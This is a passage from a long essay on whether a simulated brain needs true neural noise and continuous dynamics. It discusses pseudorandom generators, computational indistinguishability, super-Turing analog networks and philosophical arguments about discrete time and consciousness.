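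Hartmann and colleagues suggest that neuroscientists may have mistaken an efficient code for a noisy one. A code that wastes no capacity has no predictable repetition, so it looks random to anyone who can't see the whole brain and its input. But their model is very abstract, with neurons that are either on or off and each time step representing roughly 25 milliseconds. Its spike counts were also less variable than those in most of the monkey recordings.

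*Stochasticity from function* (Dold, Bytschok and colleagues, 2018) tests whether a network can do without noise even when its task is to handle probabilities. In the networks they studied, each pattern of active neurons stands for a possible state of the world, and the network represents a state's probability by how often it visits that pattern. Such models normally give every neuron a stream of random input spikes. The researchers replaced these with spikes from other networks doing similar tasks. This input was less random, because neurons often fired in regular bursts, and it made the receiving neurons respond too sharply to small changes in voltage. Rescaling the connections corrected the problem, and learning could also compensate for inputs that rose and fell together. The deterministic networks then matched the precision of networks with ideal noise.

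Recordings may not easily show whether the brain is a chaotic network without noise or a network with weaker connections and random input. Dasgupta and colleagues compared the two in an abstract for the *25th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* (2016). They found that the networks' spontaneous activity was indistinguishable unless an observer recorded most of the neurons at once.

Researchers also disagree about how much physical noise affects spikes. Hartmann and colleagues cite experiments in which synapses became almost deterministic under realistic conditions, which fits poorly with the low release probabilities that *Noisy Synaptic Conductance* reports for living animals. Dold and colleagues accept that single release sites are random but think the randomness largely averages out over many of them. With a release probability of 0.3, the combined input from ten synapses varies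 by about 48% of its mean, and the input from 1,000 by only about 5%. But the average excitation and inhibition that a cortical neuron receives nearly cancel, while their random variations add up, so a 5% variation in each can be large compared with the average net input.

A scanned brain may cope less well without noise than the networks of Hartmann and Dold, which learned, or had their connections adjusted, to work without it. A person's synapses and thresholds developed with noise. If a programmer copies them exactly and then switches the noise off, neurons that relied on fluctuations to reach threshold may fall silent, even though a brain that had developed without noise would have been fine. In Hartmann's model, when a neuron fires too rarely, its threshold falls and it becomes easier to trigger. A simulated brain with the same mechanism might recover its normal firing rates after a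 while, but the changed thresholds could also alter how it responds to particular inputs.

### Useful noise and conscious noise

There is moderate evidence that noise helps a brain to work. The experiments on weak stimuli support this, though inconsistently, and the models of ambiguous images and learning suggest plausible ways that noise could help. However, the deterministic networks show that other irregular activity can often have the same effect, which weakens the claim.

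A separate claim is that noise is part of what makes a brain conscious. *A Neuronal Noise Critique of Integrated Information Theory* (2021) comes closest to making it. The theory it criticises ties consciousness to how strongly the parts of a system act as an integrated whole. The paper points out that the same person's brain responds differently to the same stimulus, and suggests that this noise could offer clues to how the brain generates conscious perception. However, the evidence it cites is about performance, such as how noise affects decisions in simulated networks and simplifies calculations with probabilities. Noise could be useful to a conscious brain without being part of what makes it conscious. A working brain depends far more on blood flow than on noise, but that alone doesn't show that a simulated brain needs blood.

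Direct evidence for the second claim would be hard to get. An experimenter would have to change the noise without changing anything the brain does, and then find that the person's experience had changed. But people reveal their experience through what they say and do, which the experiment would have kept the same.

Leaving out noise could still deprive a simulated person of consciousness indirectly, by stopping the activity that consciousness depends on. In Dehaene and Changeux's model, a steady current represents the chemical signals that keep the brain awake. When this current was too low, even strong, long stimuli failed to ignite the network. A simulated brain whose neurons all sat 2 millivolts below threshold could be similarly unresponsive. Random input might make it responsive again, but a slightly larger steady current might too.

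## Can pseudorandom numbers replace the brain's noise?

Simulating a brain's synaptic failures takes an enormous supply of random numbers. Each of the 36 million synapses in Nolte and colleagues' model had two random number generators, one for releases triggered by spikes and one for spontaneous releases, and both followed deterministic rules.

### How a generator works

A very small generator can multiply the last number by 5, add 3, and keep the remainder after dividing by 16. From a seed of 7 it produces 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0, 3, 2, 13, 4 and 7, and then repeats. To simulate a synapse that releases transmitter about 30% of the time, the program takes the next number whenever a spike arrives and releases transmitter if the number is below 5. Over a full cycle, 5 of 16 spikes trigger a release, or 31%. But the even and odd numbers alternate, and the pattern of releases repeats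 every 16 spikes.

Practical generators use much larger numbers and scramble them more thoroughly. *Parallel Random Numbers* (Salmon, Moraes and colleagues, 2011) introduced several for supercomputers. Each offers at least 2⁶⁴ separate streams, and Salmon and colleagues report that each stream produces at least 2¹²⁸ numbers before repeating. If a simulation of a human brain drew a number for each of 100 trillion synapses at every 0.1-millisecond step, a single stream would last about 11 trillion years.

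Developers also run statistical tests, because even a program that simply counts up to 2¹²⁸ has a long period. Salmon's generators passed a demanding set of tests called BigCrush, but Salmon and Moraes warn in *Random123*, the documentation for their software, that the generators are unsuitable for cryptography, where an opponent searches for a pattern. The Mersenne Twister, Python's default generator, is also unsuitable for cryptography. Its period is 2¹⁹⁹³⁷ − 1, yet anyone who sees 624 consecutive outputs can calculate all the rest.

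### Could a brain detect the difference?

Cryptographers use a stricter standard, computational indistinguishability. Imagine a program that reads a long string of bits and outputs 1 or 0. Someone runs it many times on truly random strings and many times on a generator's output, with a new random seed each time. The program's advantage is

|P(1 on generator output) − P(1 on truly random bits)|

where P is the probability of the result in brackets. A generator meets the standard if no efficient program has more than a negligible advantage. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the seed's length, and "negligible" means that the advantage shrinks faster than one divided by any such power. Such generators exist if, as cryptographers generally assume, some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. An inefficient test is always available, because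 a program can try every seed, but a 256-bit seed has about 10⁷⁷ possible values.

A simulated brain could serve as a test for telling pseudorandom numbers from truly random ones. Suppose that noise from a cryptographic generator gave the simulated person more seizures than true randomness would, or made them complain more often that their experience felt strange. The simulation, plus a few lines of code to detect seizures or complaints, could then tell the generator's output from true randomness measurably better than chance. Simulating eighty years of life would take roughly 2⁹¹ synapse updates, which is far less computation than trying 2²⁵⁶ seeds. So if the generator is as secure as cryptographers believe, there can't be a measurable difference in seizures or complaints.

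The argument covers anything a program can efficiently calculate from the states of the neurons and synapses, including firing rates and memories. It isn't quite a proof for any particular generator, because the definition of pseudorandomness concerns what happens as seeds get longer. It also leaves out the generator's own memory, where the difference from true randomness is obvious. If consciousness depends on something that no program could calculate from neural states, the argument doesn't apply.

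Faster, non-cryptographic generators lack this guarantee, but their flaws would matter only if the brain were sensitive to them. A neural circuit is unlikely to exploit the Mersenne Twister's flaw by accident, because it would have to unscramble 624 successive numbers digit by digit, but simpler flaws are more dangerous.

### Short periods and shared noise

Specialised chips often generate pseudorandom numbers with a shift register, which needs little circuitry. It is a row of binary digits that move along one place at each step while a simple rule fills the gap. *Ultra-Fast Data-Mining Hardware Architecture Based on Stochastic Computing* explains that the number of steps before the sequence repeats grows exponentially with the number of digits. With 16 digits, the sequence repeats after at most 65,535 steps. If the register advanced once every 0.1 milliseconds, the noise would repeat at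 least every 6.6 seconds and could impose a rhythm on the network.

Parallel computers create another problem, because a conventional generator calculates each number from the one before. Thousands of processors can't draw from the same sequence without waiting for one another. If each processor runs its own copy from the same seed, synapses on different processors fail together. If 1,000 synapses with a release probability of 0.3 all use the same random number, either all of them release transmitter or none do. The standard deviation of their combined input is then about 153% of the mean, instead of about 5% with independent failures. Different seeds don't always make the failures independent. In the small generator above, a synapse with a seed of 6 has the same successes and failures as one with a seed of 7, but one spike earlier.

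Jordan, Petrovici and colleagues (2019), in *Deterministic networks for probabilistic computing*, measured the damage shared noise can do. Their main example was a network of 100 on-off neurons, much like those Dold and colleagues studied, that had to visit different patterns of activity with the right probabilities. Each neuron received noise from 200 sources, drawn from a pool of 222. Two neurons therefore shared about 180 sources on average (200²/222), which would give their noise a correlation of about 0.9.

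The team measured how often six of the neurons visited each of their 64 possible patterns and compared these frequencies with the correct probabilities. The error became small in longer runs when every neuron had private noise, but remained substantial even in long runs when the neurons drew on the shared pool. Enlarging the pool reduced the error roughly in proportion to the pool's size.

Replacing the random sources with a deterministic network of neurons also solved the problem. Over a wide range of pool sizes, the error was about as small as with private noise, although the receiving neurons still shared many sources. The error stayed small because inhibitory neurons in the noise network push its activity back down when it rises, so the sources' fluctuations partly offset one another. This nearly cancels the correlation that comes from sharing them. The method failed only when the pool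 was barely larger than the number of inputs per neuron, because the noise network then got stuck in a single state. Otherwise, a few hundred neurons could supply noise to many networks of thousands of neurons each.

Jordan and colleagues found the same pattern in a network that had learned to generate handwritten digits, odd ones twice as often as even ones. In their 2017 preprint, they add that shared noise does little harm when a network strongly favours a few patterns, as in classification, but much more when it has to produce many different ones. They also warn that a network trained with one kind of noise will not perform well if the correlations in the noise change. This would apply to a scanned brain, since its synapses developed with the brain's own noise.

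Shared noise is mainly a risk for chips with few generators or limited bandwidth. On an ordinary supercomputer, 2⁶⁴ streams would give each of a human brain's 100 trillion synapses more than 180,000 of its own.

### How one spike can change later random outcomes

Tests of a generator's output miss another difference from the brain, which is that an extra spike in the simulation changes which random numbers later spikes draw. Suppose spikes reach a synapse at 10, 30 and 50 milliseconds and draw 6, 1 and 8 from the small generator. Only the spike at 30 milliseconds causes a release. If another spike arrives at 20 milliseconds, it draws the 1 and causes a release, so the spike at 30 milliseconds draws the 8 and fails. Nolte and colleagues had to allow for this effect when they added a spike to their model. Each run looks normal by itself, and the problem appears only when someone compares what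 happened with what would have happened without the added spike.

In Nolte's model each synapse had its own generators, so the shift directly affected only the synapse that received the extra spike. If a whole brain drew its noise from one sequence, an extra spike in the visual cortex could immediately change which synapses failed in the frontal lobe, even with no neural pathway between them.

A counter-based generator, the kind that Salmon and colleagues developed, avoids this. According to the *Random123* documentation, it calculates the Nth number directly from N, without producing the earlier ones first. If the programmer gives each synapse its own key and uses the time step as N, the spike at 30 milliseconds gets the number for step 300 at that synapse, whether or not another spike arrived at 20 milliseconds.

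Functionalists have some reason to care whether a simulation's synapses all draw on one sequence of pseudorandom numbers. Most functionalists require more of a system than the right series of states, because a film of a brain's activity would also show that series. The system must also be one that would have responded correctly to different input. Sharing one sequence of random numbers adds links between distant synapses that the brain doesn't have. A counter-based generator removes these links and takes little computation.

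But the extra links probably don't threaten consciousness, because they change which spikes fail without changing how likely failure is across seeds. A living synapse may have similar links, since an extra spike disturbs the molecules around it, and their later collisions could affect whether the next spike succeeds. The counter-based generator may be less lifelike in this respect, because it fixes in advance the random number each synapse will get at every moment.

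If the brain's noise comes from the classical motion of molecules, the brain is as deterministic as a simulation with a fixed seed. A stricter functionalist might object that, given the complete state of the computer, a simulated synapse's next release is either certain or impossible, whereas the brain's synapse has a 30% chance. But on that assumption, the 30% describes a synapse whose exact molecular state we are ignoring, just as it describes a simulated synapse whose seed we are ignoring. If the right computation only requires the right probabilities given the states of neurons and synapses, both systems perform it.

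### Noise with a hidden cause

Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that pseudorandom noise with a long enough period would be good enough for an emulation, unless the brain's noise contains important "hidden variables". They thought an emulation was very unlikely to need true randomness, but accepted that the strength and frequencies of the noise might matter.

A hidden variable would be an unnoticed cause that makes apparently random events informative. Suppose a synapse fails more often when a chemical that signals hunger is present. A programmer who replaced the failures with independent random numbers would keep the average failure rate but lose the information about hunger. Similarly, a programmer who treated all the variability in Hires and colleagues' mouse recordings as noise would have erased much of the response to touch.

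True random numbers would erase the signal as thoroughly as pseudorandom ones. This is therefore a model error, and the remedy is to find the cause and put it in the equations. Sandberg and Bostrom grouped indeterministic free will with hidden variables. They saw no evidence for either, though current observations don't obviously rule them out.

### Is the brain's noise too wild to simulate?

Shores argues that pseudorandom numbers may not easily imitate the brain's noise. He cites findings that this noise resembles 1/f noise, in which a fluctuation's power is inversely proportional to its frequency, so slower fluctuations are stronger. The mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot classed such noise as "wild" because extreme events happen far more often than a bell curve predicts and each event can influence others long afterwards. Shores writes only that wild randomness "might not be so easily" simulated.

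Neither property is hard to program. Statisticians routinely turn evenly spread random numbers into other distributions, and 1/f noise can be made from them too. Extreme events can be produced by calculating u^(−2/3), where u is a random number between 0 and 1. The results average 3, but about one in a thousand exceeds 100 and one in a million exceeds 10,000. Their variance is infinite, the feature Mandelbrot emphasised. With 32-bit random numbers the largest possible result is about 2.6 million, so the computer cuts off the most extreme events. A neuron does too, since its voltage normally stays between about −100 and +50 millivolts.

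A program can produce noise with long-lasting influence by simulating 30 dice. It rolls the first at every step, the second at every other step, the third at every fourth step, and so on, and adds up the numbers showing. The total approximates 1/f noise. With 0.1-millisecond steps, the program rolls the slowest die about once every 15 hours, so a single roll can affect the total for that long.

Shores also argues that even if a programmer could reproduce this noise, it might make the emulation diverge so far from the original that it became a different person. But a second run of the original brain would also diverge from the first, even without wild noise.

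### Unpredictable quantum states

A different argument holds that the brain may contain a kind of unpredictability that no random numbers can supply. Aaronson (2013) explores this idea in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, although he says he remains sceptical of it. He calls this unpredictability Knightian freedom, after the economist Frank Knight. A system has Knightian freedom if no outside observer, however advanced their technology, could calculate even the probabilities of its behaviour without destroying the system.

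Ordinary quantum randomness doesn't qualify. Nobody can predict when a radioactive atom will decay, but physicists can calculate the probabilities precisely. Aaronson imagines a robot that gets its random numbers from radioactive decay. He finds it hard to believe that the robot would lose its free will if someone replaced the decaying atoms with a pseudorandom simulation.

Knightian freedom would need another source, and Aaronson finds only one candidate in known physics, the state of the early universe. Some particles might still carry quantum states from that time, which he calls freebits, that no later large-scale event determined. An observer couldn't learn such a state by measuring it, because quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown state and a measurement generally disturbs it. A photon carrying a freebit might strike the brain and move a few molecules near a sodium channel. If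 this opened the channel, a neuron might fire, and chaos could amplify the difference until it changed a decision.

The amplification is plausible, since Nolte's model magnified tiny disturbances in a similar way. Whether freebits exist or reach the brain is much less clear. Aaronson considers photons left over from the Big Bang, but these date from about 380,000 years after it, and the hot matter that emitted them may have determined their states. They also wouldn't reach someone deep in a mine.

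The brain's ordinary noise is another difficulty. Aaronson accepts that a butterfly could change whether it storms in Shanghai next year, but expects it would hardly change the probability of a storm, because so many other random events also affect the outcome. He thinks brains may be different, since a neuron close to its threshold could let a single freebit change the probability of a decision. But in Nolte's model, synaptic noise alone makes two runs diverge within tens of milliseconds, so a freebit, like the butterfly, might hardly change the probabilities.

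Aaronson's main concern about identity is copying. If a computer could run a perfect copy of someone, people would face practical puzzles, such as whether to travel to Mars by sending a scan and destroying the body on Earth. These puzzles wouldn't arise if some relevant details of the brain couldn't be copied, but he stresses that the puzzles are no evidence that minds can't be copied. That depends on whether the smallest details that matter for thought are large enough to measure without disturbing them, which he considers an open scientific question.

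In the objection Aaronson takes most seriously, an intelligent computer program settles close decisions using the movements of a gerbil in a box, and the gerbil has Knightian freedom. It seems absurd that the program should gain freedom from the gerbil and lose it when someone disconnects the box. Aaronson replies that the gerbil is easy to separate from the program, while the brain's microscopic noise may be impossible to separate from its thinking. This reply would fail if neuroscientists found that they could replace the noise without affecting thought.

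None of this implies that a simulated brain would be unconscious. Aaronson sets consciousness aside and treats Knightian freedom only as a plausible requirement for free will. He adds that people might have it and still not be conscious or free for other reasons. He would treat deleting the last copy of an emulation as murder, whether or not it has experiences, because the deletion destroys something irreplaceable.

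### Physical randomness in a digital simulation

Anyone who thinks the noise must be physically random can still accept a digital simulation that gets its random numbers from a physical source. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested a quantum generator. *Brain-Inspired Hardware Solutions for Inference in Bayesian Networks* describes a circuit that amplifies a resistor's thermal noise and turns it into random bits with chosen probabilities.

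A quantum device could produce outcomes that nothing earlier had determined. Aaronson explains that experiments on pairs of entangled particles rule out predetermined results unless influences travel faster than light or the particles are secretly correlated with the experimenters' choices of what to measure. The brain's own noise may not be undetermined in this way. He quotes the neuroscientist Christof Koch as saying that nobody yet knows how much of the randomness in neurons comes from quantum events and how much from ordinary molecular motion. A quantum generator would not provide Knightian freedom, because its probabilities are known.

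Physical randomness doesn't remove the problem of the extra spike either. If the device stores its numbers in a queue, an extra spike uses up the next number and shifts all the later ones, just as it does with a seeded generator.

The queue also makes it harder to believe that consciousness depends on true randomness. Suppose the device produced all of today's numbers yesterday and saved them on a disk. The numbers are just as random, but every outcome is already fixed when today's simulation starts. Someone who thinks consciousness needs physical chance must either say that the person is unconscious today, although fresh numbers would have made them conscious, or accept that the chance events can happen before the experience begins. If those events can happen a day earlier, it is hard to see why a single randomly chosen seed would not be enough.

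## Does consciousness need continuous change?

A programmer can add noise to a simulated brain, from a seed or from a physical device, but each number in the computer's memory will still jump from one value to the next. This leads to two objections. The first is that continuous quantities let a brain compute things that no digital computer can, so the simulation would eventually think or behave differently. The second is that experience itself requires continuous change, so a simulation would have no experience even if its behaviour were perfect. Mathematicians have studied the first objection, which is about computing power, in detail.

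### Networks more powerful than any digital computer

Computer scientists measure computing power against the Turing machine, an idealised computer that applies a finite set of rules to a finite set of symbols and never runs out of memory. It cannot solve every problem. For example, Alan Turing showed that no program can work out, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever.

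In *Analog Computation via Neural Networks*, Siegelmann and Sontag (1994) proved that a network of simple neurons can solve even problems like this. Each neuron's new activity is the sum of its weighted inputs, with sums below 0 set to 0 and sums above 1 set to 1. The network has a fixed number of neurons and updates in steps. Its only unusual feature is that a connection strength can be any real number, including one with infinitely many digits and no pattern.

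All the extra power comes from those digits. Suppose someone lists every possible program and builds a connection whose strength is 0.01101…, where each digit is 1 if the corresponding program stops and 0 if it doesn't. The network checks the fifth program by multiplying the number by ten four times, dropping the whole part each time. This leaves 0.1…, so the fifth program stops. Siegelmann and Sontag's construction is more elaborate, with about 1,000 neurons and a connection strength that encodes an infinite series of logic circuits in base 9. A single irrational strength is enough, but if every strength is a fraction, the network is no more powerful than a Turing machine.

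Nobody could deliberately build such a connection, because nobody knows the digits. Siegelmann (2003), in *Neural and Super-Turing Computing*, replies that a constant can affect a physical system without anyone knowing its exact value. The planets move according to the exact strength of gravity, although physicists can't measure it exactly. But Siegelmann concedes that if fractions replaced such constants, the system would behave in much the same way over any finite time. Only its behaviour over infinite time depends on the precise values.

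This is a large concession because a human life is finite. Turing's problem is unsolvable only because it covers infinitely many programs. An ordinary computer can store any finite list of answers in a table, so no record of what a person said and did could prove that their brain had computed something a Turing machine can't.

### Continuous, random and chaotic functions

Seth's more modest claim, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, is that a Turing machine can't compute functions with continuous variables, random elements or unlimited sensitivity to starting conditions. A digital computer can approximate some of these functions, as scientific models routinely do, but the approximation is generally not exact.

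Seth doubts that everything a brain does is computation, though his argument is compatible with the idea that a Turing machine can compute any function a physical system can compute. Digestion and the circulation of blood aren't computations, and consciousness might not be one either. It might depend on continuous electromagnetic fields, on transmitters that diffuse freely, or on fine timing. In a Turing machine, only the order of the steps matters, and a step can take a microsecond or a century. If Seth is right, a simulated brain could lack consciousness for reasons unrelated to its accuracy.

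The chaotic functions on Seth's list look the least convincing. Chaos makes precise prediction harder to compute, but not impossible. Given a starting state and well-behaved equations, a program can follow a chaotic trajectory as closely as anyone likes for any finite time, provided it uses enough digits and accurate enough steps. In spiking models, however, no finite number of digits can settle whether a voltage exactly touches the threshold or falls infinitesimally short of it. Such exact ties don't matter in practice in a noisy brain.

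*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) summarises Landgrebe and Smith's argument that consciousness depends on chaotic coupling between the brain, the body and the environment. Engineers design digital computers to suppress chaos, and a computer can at best approximate the equations that describe this coupling. Campero and colleagues also cite Pour-El and Richards, who showed that some differential equations have exact solutions that no digital computer can calculate.

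That result shows that such equations exist, but it doesn't show that neurons obey one. The leaky integrate-and-fire equation has a solution that a computer can calculate to any number of digits. Campero and colleagues themselves think it remains to be seen whether brains compute anything that digital computers can't, and whether consciousness would need it. The point about engineers is true of a computer's circuits, which have to give the same result every time. But a program running on them can still be chaotic, as Nolte and colleagues' model of cortex was. The coupling needn't be simulated if the simulated brain controls a robot in the real world.

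Klatzmann and Doerig (2026), in *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, accept that a digital computer can't reproduce the exact trajectory of a continuous chaotic system, but ask why that should matter for consciousness. They too compare the brain with the weather, where models lose the exact trajectory but still capture how a hurricane forms and moves. They think anyone who believes brains are different has to make a testable prediction. One they suggest is that a person is conscious only when the brain is at certain locations on its chaotic attractor. Even if experiments confirmed this, a simulated brain on the same attractor would also visit those locations.

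### How noise removes the extra power

Siegelmann's network works only if its numbers are exact. To read each new digit, it multiplies the stored number by ten, which also makes any error ten times larger. If the stored number is wrong by one part in a million, the network can read only about six digits correctly.

Maass and Orponen proved a much more general result in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*. They considered any system that has a bounded set of possible states and updates in steps, with noise randomly shifting its state after each step. The system reads a sequence of inputs and must answer yes or no, with a probability of being right that exceeds one half by some fixed amount. Such a system can recognise only what mathematicians call regular languages, even if its connection strengths are arbitrary real numbers, its running time is unlimited and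 the noise is arbitrarily weak, provided the noise's probability distribution is reasonably smooth.

A regular language is a set of sequences that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise. Such a machine needs only two states to track whether the number of spikes so far is odd or even, but it can't check whether the brackets match in a text of any length, because there is no limit to how many open brackets it might have to track. A Turing machine can do this. Noise therefore takes the analog network from more powerful than a Turing machine to less powerful, and a digital computer with enough ordinary memory can match the noisy network.

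If two states of a system are extremely close, noise makes everything that follows almost equally probable from either, so the system can't reliably use the difference between them. A bounded set of states therefore has room for only a finite number that are far enough apart to be useful.

Maass and Orponen also apply their theorem to spiking neurons. They divide time into windows, for example of 30 milliseconds, and describe each neuron by how many spikes it fired in the window and exactly when. A brain would have an astronomical number of useful states, but storing one of them would take relatively little memory. Suppose each of 86 billion neurons had 100 distinguishable voltages. The number of possible combinations would have 172 billion digits, yet a computer could record the current combination in about 75 gigabytes.

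The type of noise matters too. Maass and Orponen showed that an analog network can recognise any given regular language perfectly if the noise never moves the state by more than some small distance. Bell-curve noise is more damaging because it has a tiny chance of moving the state almost anywhere. Maass and Sontag proved in *Analog neural nets with Gaussian or other common noise distributions* that networks with this kind of noise can't recognise many regular languages. For example, over a long enough input, such a network would lose track of whether it had received an odd or an even number of spikes.

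*Super-Turing Computation*, a UMass Amherst page on Siegelmann's work, describes a counterexample of sorts: a network that flips a coin whose probability of landing heads is a real number. The neurons receive only heads or tails, never the probability itself, but the network is still more powerful than a Turing machine because it can estimate the digits of the probability by counting heads.

Reading digits this way is very slow, because each additional binary digit takes about four times as many flips. A synapse with a fixed release probability would be such a coin. If it received five spikes per second for 80 years, its roughly 13 billion successes and failures would be enough to determine only about 18 binary digits of that probability. Real release probabilities also change with use, so the later digits would not stay the same long enough to be read. The randomness in this network comes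 only from the coin, whereas Maass and Orponen's theorem applies when noise affects the whole state, as it does in a brain.

In *Is the Brain Analog or Digital?*, Eliasmith (2000) uses information theory to address the question. He distinguishes systems that are discrete in state, whose quantities take only certain values, from systems that are discrete in time, which change only at certain moments. A neuron's output seems discrete in state, because the neuron either fires or doesn't, but it isn't obviously discrete in time, because the interval between two spikes can have any length. In principle, the digits of that length could carry unlimited information.

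Noise prevents this. If intervals last up to 100 milliseconds and the receiving neurons can detect differences of 1 millisecond, an interval has about 100 usable values, or less than 7 binary digits of information. Noise also limits voltages. In the 100-picofarad cell described earlier, the 15 millivolts between the starting voltage and the threshold are about 2,300 times the thermal noise, so the voltage carries roughly 11 binary digits, compared with the 24 digits of precision in the standard 32-bit format.

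Eliasmith concludes that the brain is digital at the level that explains cognition. The limit on how much information neurons can transmit does not support so strong a conclusion. It shows that a digital description can capture all the information one neuron passes to another, but the voltage still changes continuously. This evidence makes the argument from computing power look weak, but it does not count against the view that continuous change matters for experience whether or not it carries information.

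### Pausing the clock

*The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*, an essay in The Transmitter, describes a thought experiment in which someone claims that a simulated neural network is conscious, and its owner slows the computer's clock to one cycle per year. Would the network be frozen in a single subjective state for a year? The essay compares consciousness to music, which exists only as it flows through time. According to the essay, most theories of consciousness, including global workspace theory, seem to assume brain activity that unfolds continuously.

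The neuroscientist Dean Buonomano argues that a digital computer can't support conscious experience, in particular the sense that time is flowing. *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (Dror, Bergerbest and Salti, 2025) summarises his reasoning. Consciousness, like life, is a process that unfolds in continuous time, whereas a digital computer works in discrete, simulated time, and pausing it doesn't change the result. Buonomano doesn't tie consciousness to living matter, and leaves open that an artificial system with continuous dynamics might have it.

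*Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) draws a similar contrast between brains and language models. Nobody can pause a child's brain while the child is catching a ball, and if someone could, the ball would keep moving. This is true in the physical world, but a simulation could pause the child and the ball together, then resume both.

The thought experiment also confuses a computer that someone has paused with one that someone could pause. If a future technology could freeze every particle in a living brain for a year and then release it, the person would carry on mid-sentence. It would be odd to conclude that people are unconscious now because someone might later freeze them. So the argument needs to show that the gaps between updates matter even when nobody pauses the computer. If a simulation with 0.1-millisecond steps runs in real time, no gap lasts longer than a ten-thousandth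 of a second.

Long pauses are still a puzzle for functionalists. Campero and colleagues quote Shiller, who asks what happens if someone pauses a computation for a thousand years midway through an experience. Does the experience last for a thousand years, or does the person feel nothing in that time? The simulated person couldn't tell us which. The computer calculates the next state from stored numbers that don't change during the pause, so the person would have no memory of it. A functionalist can consistently reply that the pause isn't part of the computation and therefore adds no experience.

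Functionalists can also make speed a requirement for consciousness. Campero and colleagues describe a proposal that correct timing is part of some computing tasks, such as controlling a machine in real time. On this view, a simulated brain that ran a thousand times too slowly would be doing the wrong computation. A faster computer would fix this, but shorter time steps would make it worse, because they give the same computer more work.

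Another problem with Buonomano's appeal to the flow of time is that time may not flow. In *Dean Buonomano explores the concept of time in neuroscience and physics*, an interview by Middlebrooks (2025), he says neuroscientists like to say that only the present exists and that time flows, and they expect physicists to find the mistake if physics implies otherwise. If physicists are right that the past and future are as real as the present, the feeling of flow can't come from time literally passing. It would have to come from something else, such as the way each brain state depends on earlier ones and contains traces of them, which is also true of a simulated brain's states.

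At least one theory of consciousness uses discrete time. *A Theory of Consciousness from a Theoretical Computer Science Perspective* (2021) defines an idealised machine with a small memory that acts as the stage for consciousness and holds one chunk of information at a time. The machine's clock ticks about ten times a second, a rate taken from the brain's alpha rhythm. The discrete clock is part of the machine's definition and not a finding about brains, but it shows that a theory of consciousness doesn't have to assume continuous time.

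### Smooth experience and continuous experience

The most natural evidence for a continuous mind is that experience doesn't seem to come in steps. A rising siren sounds as if it passes through every pitch on the way up. In *Consciousness & Continuity*, Lee calls such experiences smooth and contrasts them with gappy ones, such as hearing a C followed by an F sharp. One might infer that a discrete experience would have to be gappy, so a smooth one must be continuous.

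Lee rejects the first step. Suppose that experienced pitch could take only whole-number values, and experienced time only whole-number moments. A siren that went through pitches 1, 2, 3 and 4 at four successive moments would skip nothing, because there is no pitch between 2 and 3. If it went 1, 2, 7, 8, it would skip pitches 3 to 6. Lee calls the first pattern contiguous, meaning that neighbouring moments have neighbouring pitches. It is discrete but has no missing values, so a listener couldn't tell it from a continuous rise by introspection.

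Lee goes further and argues that people with the most faith in introspection should, if anything, prefer the discrete view. The argument covers space as well as time. For example, a blue sky can look perfectly uniform whether the experience of it has infinitely many parts or just very many.

Lee also distinguishes the structure of an experience from the structure of the brain activity behind it. A person can experience redness without any part of the brain turning red, and a continuous experience might similarly come from a discrete process. We can infer continuous neural activity from smooth experience only if we assume that the two share the same structure.

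Some researchers think perception is discrete. When people watch a spinning wheel under steady light, it sometimes seems to turn backwards for a while, as wheels do in films. Film cameras cause this effect by taking separate frames, so the brain may also take snapshots, perhaps about ten per second. Another explanation is that neurons that detect opposite directions of motion compete, and those for the wrong direction occasionally dominate. If the brain took snapshots of the whole scene, two identical wheels side by side should reverse together, but often only one does.

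Clear evidence that experience comes in snapshots would show that experience doesn't have to be continuous. But the voltages that produced each snapshot would still change continuously, and that change could be necessary for consciousness. The evidence would therefore leave open whether a brain simulated in time steps could be conscious.

### Continuous processes that shape discrete events

Milinkovic and Aru base their case for continuity on how brains compute. Borjan Milinkovic explains their theory, biological computationalism, in Research in Estonia's *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness*. The brain's computation is hybrid, because discrete events such as spikes arise from continuous voltages, chemical gradients and diffusing ions, and in turn change them. It also has no clean boundary between software and hardware, so a change to an ion channel or a dendrite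 (a branch on which a neuron receives input) changes the computation itself. Finally, the brain's limited energy supply shapes what it computes and how.

A digital program can handle part of this. The integrate-and-fire neuron is a hybrid model, since its voltage follows a continuous equation until a discrete spike resets it. With exact integration, a program can calculate the voltage at any moment between two steps. The programmer could also add equations for ions and electric fields. But Milinkovic would not consider better equations enough, because he thinks the brain computes by physically unfolding in time. A conscious machine might need real fields and currents that affect one another, though it wouldn't have to be alive.

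Dror and colleagues think the link between hybrid computation and consciousness is missing. Milinkovic and Aru point out that experience is unified, coherent over time and sensitive to context, and that hybrid computation could help to explain this. But they don't establish that consciousness consists partly of such computation, which might just be the way evolution happened to produce consciousness. Klatzmann and Doerig similarly point out that a person needs neurons to add two numbers but a calculator doesn't.

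### Where in the computer is the simulated network?

Functionalists face a harder question about whether the computer really has the organisation of the brain it simulates. If organisation is all that matters, the computer must have it whether or not a programmer knows what each number in its memory stands for. The two systems also match only partially. The original neuron has a voltage at 42.85 milliseconds, but a simulation with 0.1-millisecond steps stores values for 42.8 and 42.9 and nothing in between.

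The match is even worse while the computer is working through a step. A brain's neurons all change together, but halfway through a step the computer's memory may contain new voltages for some neurons and old ones for the rest, a combination the brain's equations never produce. The order of these updates depends on the type of processor and the number of cores, as The Transmitter's essay points out. One possible conclusion is that a digital computer can't have the structure of experience at all, and that only continuous, analog systems in constant exchange with their surroundings could be conscious.

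Shorter steps would not answer this objection. They bring the stored moments closer together, but they also multiply the half-finished updates.

Functionalists can appeal to their requirement that a system's states depend on one another in the right way, which already rules out a film of a brain's activity. These dependencies hold between completed steps, however the processor gets from one to the next. They don't rely on the programmer's labels, because someone who knew nothing about the program could discover them by changing numbers in memory and watching what followed. Brains also do many things, such as making proteins, that most functionalists would leave out of the relevant pattern.

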